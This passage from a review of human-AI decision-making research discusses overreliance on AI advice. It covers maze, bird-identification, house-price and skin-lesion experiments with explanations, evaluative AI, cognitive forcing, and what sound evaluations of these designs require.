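In a small third experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. In the fourth, people overrelied less when a right answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last, people chose between a maze with only a suggestion, which earned 100 credits, and one with an explanation, which earned less. They gave up about 17 more credits for the highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for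 the highlighted path than for written directions.

The team had earlier registered two similar experiments with questions about Wikipedia articles, but stopped them early because the effects looked small. They suspect participants could just skim the articles, which would fit their account. But they found the benefit only after switching to a task that suits explanations unusually well.

### When checking is worth the effort

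Vasconcelos and colleagues think of overreliance as a choice, though not always a conscious one. People can do the task themselves, check the model's answer or simply follow it, and they choose whichever seems to offer the best return for the effort. A simple way to write the value of each strategy is

p × R − c,

where p is the chance of ending up with the right answer, R is what a right answer is worth, and c is the cost of the effort.

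Suppose following the model takes no effort and gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, while checking raises that to 95 percent. Checking is then worthwhile if the effort is worth less to the person than 0.15 × R, where R is the bonus for a correct answer. That limit is 7.5 cents for a 50-cent bonus and 0.15 cents for a one-cent bonus.

On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance if it lowers the effort of checking from above that limit to below it. In a small maze, the effort is already below the limit without an explanation. In a large maze, written directions leave it above the limit, but a highlighted path brings it below.

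Bird identification has a different problem, because checking barely raises p. If, as calculated earlier, a beginner should follow ProtoPNet whether or not its prototypes look convincing, even an effortless check doesn't help her decide, so an explanation has to make checking informative as well as easy.

### What an easily checked concept or prototype would be

If a highlighted path through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall, that exit is right, and anyone can see a crossing without knowing anything about mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that highlighted image patches give less complete information, and they don't know whether their results would carry over to such patches.

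To check a concept explanation, the user has to see whether the feature is present and then know whether it supports the label. A striped chest is easy to see, but the "operational tone" of an email is harder to judge. The second step requires a rule, such as the one participants in the sparrow experiment learned about which species has a striped chest. Even then, the label can still be wrong when all six boxes are correct.

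Prototypes are harder to check because a beginner can't tell how much similarity is enough. They would be easier to check if they pointed out the detail that matters, such as a white throat, and showed a similar species that lacks it. The beginner could then judge which of the two pictures is closer to the bird being identified, which is easier than judging whether one picture is close enough.

Designers can't easily adapt the maze path that turned blue to prototype explanations. A program can detect that a path crosses a wall without knowing the right exit, but it needs independent evidence about the species to mark a prototype match as misleading.

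### Photographs of several candidate species

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, directly tested the idea of showing similar species. They asked 60 people without bird expertise to accept or reject a model's label for 30 photographs of birds. One group saw five training photographs of the predicted species, chosen for their resemblance to the new bird. The other group saw one photograph from each of the model's five highest-ranked species. Both are prototype explanations that compare whole images rather than parts. The task resembles HIVE's choice among four predictions, except that people judged only the top label.

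This works well only if the right species is among the five. When the underlying classifier's top label was wrong, the right species was among the five about 82 percent of the time.

People who saw five species accepted 50.7 percent of the model's wrong labels, compared with 77.7 percent for those who saw only the predicted species. But they also accepted fewer of its correct labels, 79.8 percent compared with 91.0 percent.

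Most of the 27-percentage-point drop in how often people followed wrong labels came from general skepticism. The extra species also helped people tell right labels from wrong ones, raising d′, the signal detection measure of this ability, from about 0.58 to 0.82. If d′ had stayed at 0.58 and people had only become as skeptical as the second group, they would have followed about 55 percent of wrong labels. Better discrimination therefore accounts for only about 5 points of the drop.

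The experiment had no label-only group, so it can't show whether photographs of five species are better than none. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, reported in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022), did include such a group. Each group had about 60 people, who saw a label and a confidence score for each bird. One group saw nothing else, another also saw up to five similar training photographs, and a third saw such photographs with five pairs of matching patches marked.

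The table compares the two experiments. Its last column applies the same rates to a model that is right 85 percent of the time, roughly the usual accuracy of these classifiers.

| What people saw | Wrong labels followed | Right labels followed | Correct decisions, half of labels wrong | Correct decisions, 15% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2022 experiment** | | | | |
| Label only | 58.8% | 89.9% | 65.5% | 82.6% |
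| Similar photographs | 66.8% | 96.3% | 64.8% | 86.8% |
| Photographs with matching patches | 46.6% | 86.0% | 69.7% | 81.1% |
| **2023 experiment** | | | | |
| Predicted species only | 77.7% | 91.0% | 56.6% | 80.7% |
| Five candidate species | 50.7% | 79.8% | 64.5% | 75.2% |

In a 2022 bird-identification study, showing people photographs that the model had selected for their resemblance to the bird raised overreliance by eight percentage points compared with showing the label alone, while marked patches lowered it by 12. This is some of the most direct evidence that prototype-like explanations can cause overreliance, and that a different display can reduce it. Everyone, including the label-only group, had also seen six representative photographs of the predicted species before each decision, so the extra trust probably came from seeing the photographs the model had selected.

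The comparison is imperfect because each group used a different classifier, and the classifiers made different mistakes on different photographs and calculated their confidence scores differently. The classifier with marked patches was also slightly less accurate, and its errors may have been easier to spot. In a comparison that does isolate the effect of the marks, people who saw them made the correct decision 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 65.7 percent for people who saw the same photographs without marks.

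(The 2023 paper cites 81.5 percent as the share of wrong labels that people accepted with similar photographs in the earlier experiment. That figure covers right and wrong labels together.)

The ranking is reversed in the last column because the designs that led people to reject more wrong labels also led them to reject more right ones, and right labels are far more common in ordinary use. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, showing five candidate species would improve their decisions only when the model was right less than about 71 percent of the time. With a more accurate model, the design could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong label did much more harm than rejecting a right one, or if rejecting a label only meant asking an expert.

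The benefit also disappeared when the 2022 experiment used photographs of everyday objects and animals. People who saw only the label made 81.6 percent correct decisions, compared with 77.2 percent for people who saw marked patches. Most people don't need help to recognize familiar things. The cost-benefit account explains why explanations wouldn't help there, but not why they would make people less accurate.

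### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

All of these designs start with a label, which people may try to confirm. Tim Miller proposed leaving out the label in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023). In this approach, evaluative AI, the user picks a possible answer and the system shows the evidence for and against it. The system may help rule out unlikely answers, but it does not have to recommend an answer.

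Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, measured the evidence for a hypothesis h from a feature x as

log(P(x given h) / P(x given not h)).

Suppose 80 percent of Savannah sparrows in a set of photographs have a visibly striped chest, compared with 20 percent of Le Conte's sparrows. Visible stripes count as log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, in favor of "Savannah sparrow" and the same amount against "Le Conte's sparrow". With only two possible species, evidence for one is always evidence against the other, so a second list of evidence would tell the user nothing new. Any benefit from showing both lists would have to come from hiding the label or from how people read them. With more options, the lists can differ in useful ways, for example by showing that two diagnoses fit almost equally well.

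The experiment was about house prices and did not use concept or prototype explanations. The 302 participants saw six facts about each of 12 houses, such as its age and location, and judged how likely its price was to be low, medium or high. The model was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it, a second saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for all three price levels but no prediction.

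| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with wrong predictions | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with right predictions | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Showing people evidence for all three prices lowered their agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 percentage points, but they also disagreed with right predictions 6.6 points more often. They took no measurable extra time, and their answers were slightly better on a score that penalizes misplaced confidence (0.27 instead of 0.29, where lower is better). By the same arithmetic as for the birds, the benefit would stop outweighing the harm once the model is right 76 percent of the time, and possibly at a lower accuracy, because people who reject a wrong price may still pick another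 wrong one.

Two of the groups never saw the prediction, so their figures measure agreement with it rather than reliance on it. Some people would have chosen the same wrong price without any AI. Le and colleagues had no group that worked without AI and no group that saw only the prediction, so we can't tell how much of the 73.9 percent came from the prediction and how much from its evidence.

Hiding the label also doesn't help when the evidence is misleading. For one house, all of the evidence supported a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. The price was high, but every participant who saw this evidence chose medium.

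Researchers have built concept-based tools for diagnosing skin lesions. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes an app in which a user uploads an image, picks one of seven diagnoses, and sees how strongly each concept, such as "regular pigmentation", counts for or against it. Another version uses unnamed features and illustrates each with five training images, much like a prototype. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) describes a system that also lets users correct the concepts in a concept bottleneck model, and uses a different color for evidence they have confirmed.

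The evaluation of the first app tested the model on 140 images and did not involve users. The model was usually about as accurate as an ordinary network, which Le and colleagues take as a sign that its evidence is accurate too. This does not follow, because the bird classifier with prototypes taken from pictures of cars was also nearly as accurate as the original, even though its evidence was useless to a person.

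A newer experiment suggests that hiding the AI's recommendation may not improve decisions. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a certain theme. The groups received no AI help, a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation or with tools for exploring alternatives, or the tools alone. The recommendations were right 70 percent of the time.

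The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in their ability to tell real themes from false ones. People with only the tools took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those with only a recommendation. Recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people required before saying a theme was present. This threshold, c in signal detection terms, fell by 0.19 with a recommendation alone and by 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation. With only the tools, it stayed close to that of the unaided group.

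At the baseline threshold of 1.16, people were very reluctant to say a theme was present, and the shift that Benk and Miller call a hidden bias brought them closer to neutral. The threshold also measures how readily people reported a theme, not how readily they followed the AI. The experiment is therefore better evidence that recommendations change how people decide than that they cause overreliance.

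### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also keep the recommendation but delay it. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing because they push people to think before accepting an answer. In the versions Le and colleagues list, people make a provisional decision first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or see it only on request. Making a provisional decision first should keep people from anchoring on the model's answer.

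The best-known test of forcing, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in 2021, used photographs of food. The AI explained its advice by listing the ingredients it had recognized, much like a concept explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, forcing reduced reliance on right predictions as well as wrong ones. They attribute this to the extra effort it took to go along with the AI. Unlike a highlighted path, forcing doesn't make the explanation easier to check, so people could be expected to reject more advice, whether right or wrong.

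For experts, underusing good advice may be the bigger problem. Le and colleagues cite two studies in which radiologists who decided first made less use of advice from an AI that was more accurate than they were. The clinicians in the ultrasound study also made their own estimates before seeing the model's, and then relied on it too little. But everyone in that study decided first, so it can't show whether the order caused this.

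People who answer before seeing the AI's advice still sometimes abandon a correct answer because of it. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports tests in which non-experts judged art and professionals judged skin images. On cases with misleading advice, accuracy fell from 51.2 to 34.0 percent in the art task and from 51.0 to 43.9 percent in dermatology. When the AI contradicted their right answers, the non-experts kept about two thirds of them and the professionals kept 85 percent. But the professionals also corrected only 10 percent of the mistakes that good advice could have fixed, compared with 31 percent for the non-experts.

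### What a convincing evaluation needs

Researchers have never tested many of these designs in a way that could show whether they support appropriate reliance. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers on prototypes in medical imaging, selected mostly for their new methods. Only 26 provided explanations based on parts or cases. Only four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful to the model, and even a faithful explanation may not help users spot errors.

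Studies that do measure reliance have mixed results. Raees and Papangelis classify the effect of interventions on appropriate reliance as positive in seven studies, negative in five, and absent or unclear in six. Each new design therefore needs to be tested for its effect on reliance.

Tests of these designs need a comparison group that sees only the model's label. This group should also receive any lesson that comes with the explanation, which the label-only group in the sparrow experiment did not. A design that changes an existing explanation should also be compared with the original version, as the marked patches were.

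The experiment also needs enough wrong predictions. Suppose people who see only the label follow half of the wrong ones. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop to 40 percent, researchers need about 385 judgments of wrong predictions in each group, and more if one person's judgments tend to go the same way. The email and sparrow experiments had roughly 180 per group. Researchers can recruit more people or show each person more errors, but people may learn to distrust a model that is wrong half the time. Researchers who show more errors should also estimate the result at the model's usual accuracy. For the five candidate species, the apparent improvement becomes a loss at that accuracy.

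Studies need to report results for correct and incorrect predictions separately, because resisting bad advice and using good advice can conflict. In the art task of the 2026 tests, people who did better on cases with misleading advice tended to do worse on cases with correct advice (a correlation of −0.42). A design that made people follow less advice of both kinds would look like a success in a study that reported only overreliance.

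Ratings of effort and clarity can help explain why a design failed, such as when people found the evidence too tedious to check, but they can't replace a record of what people decided. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants in the experiment with food photographs performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a developer who relied on ratings would have picked a design that led to worse performance.
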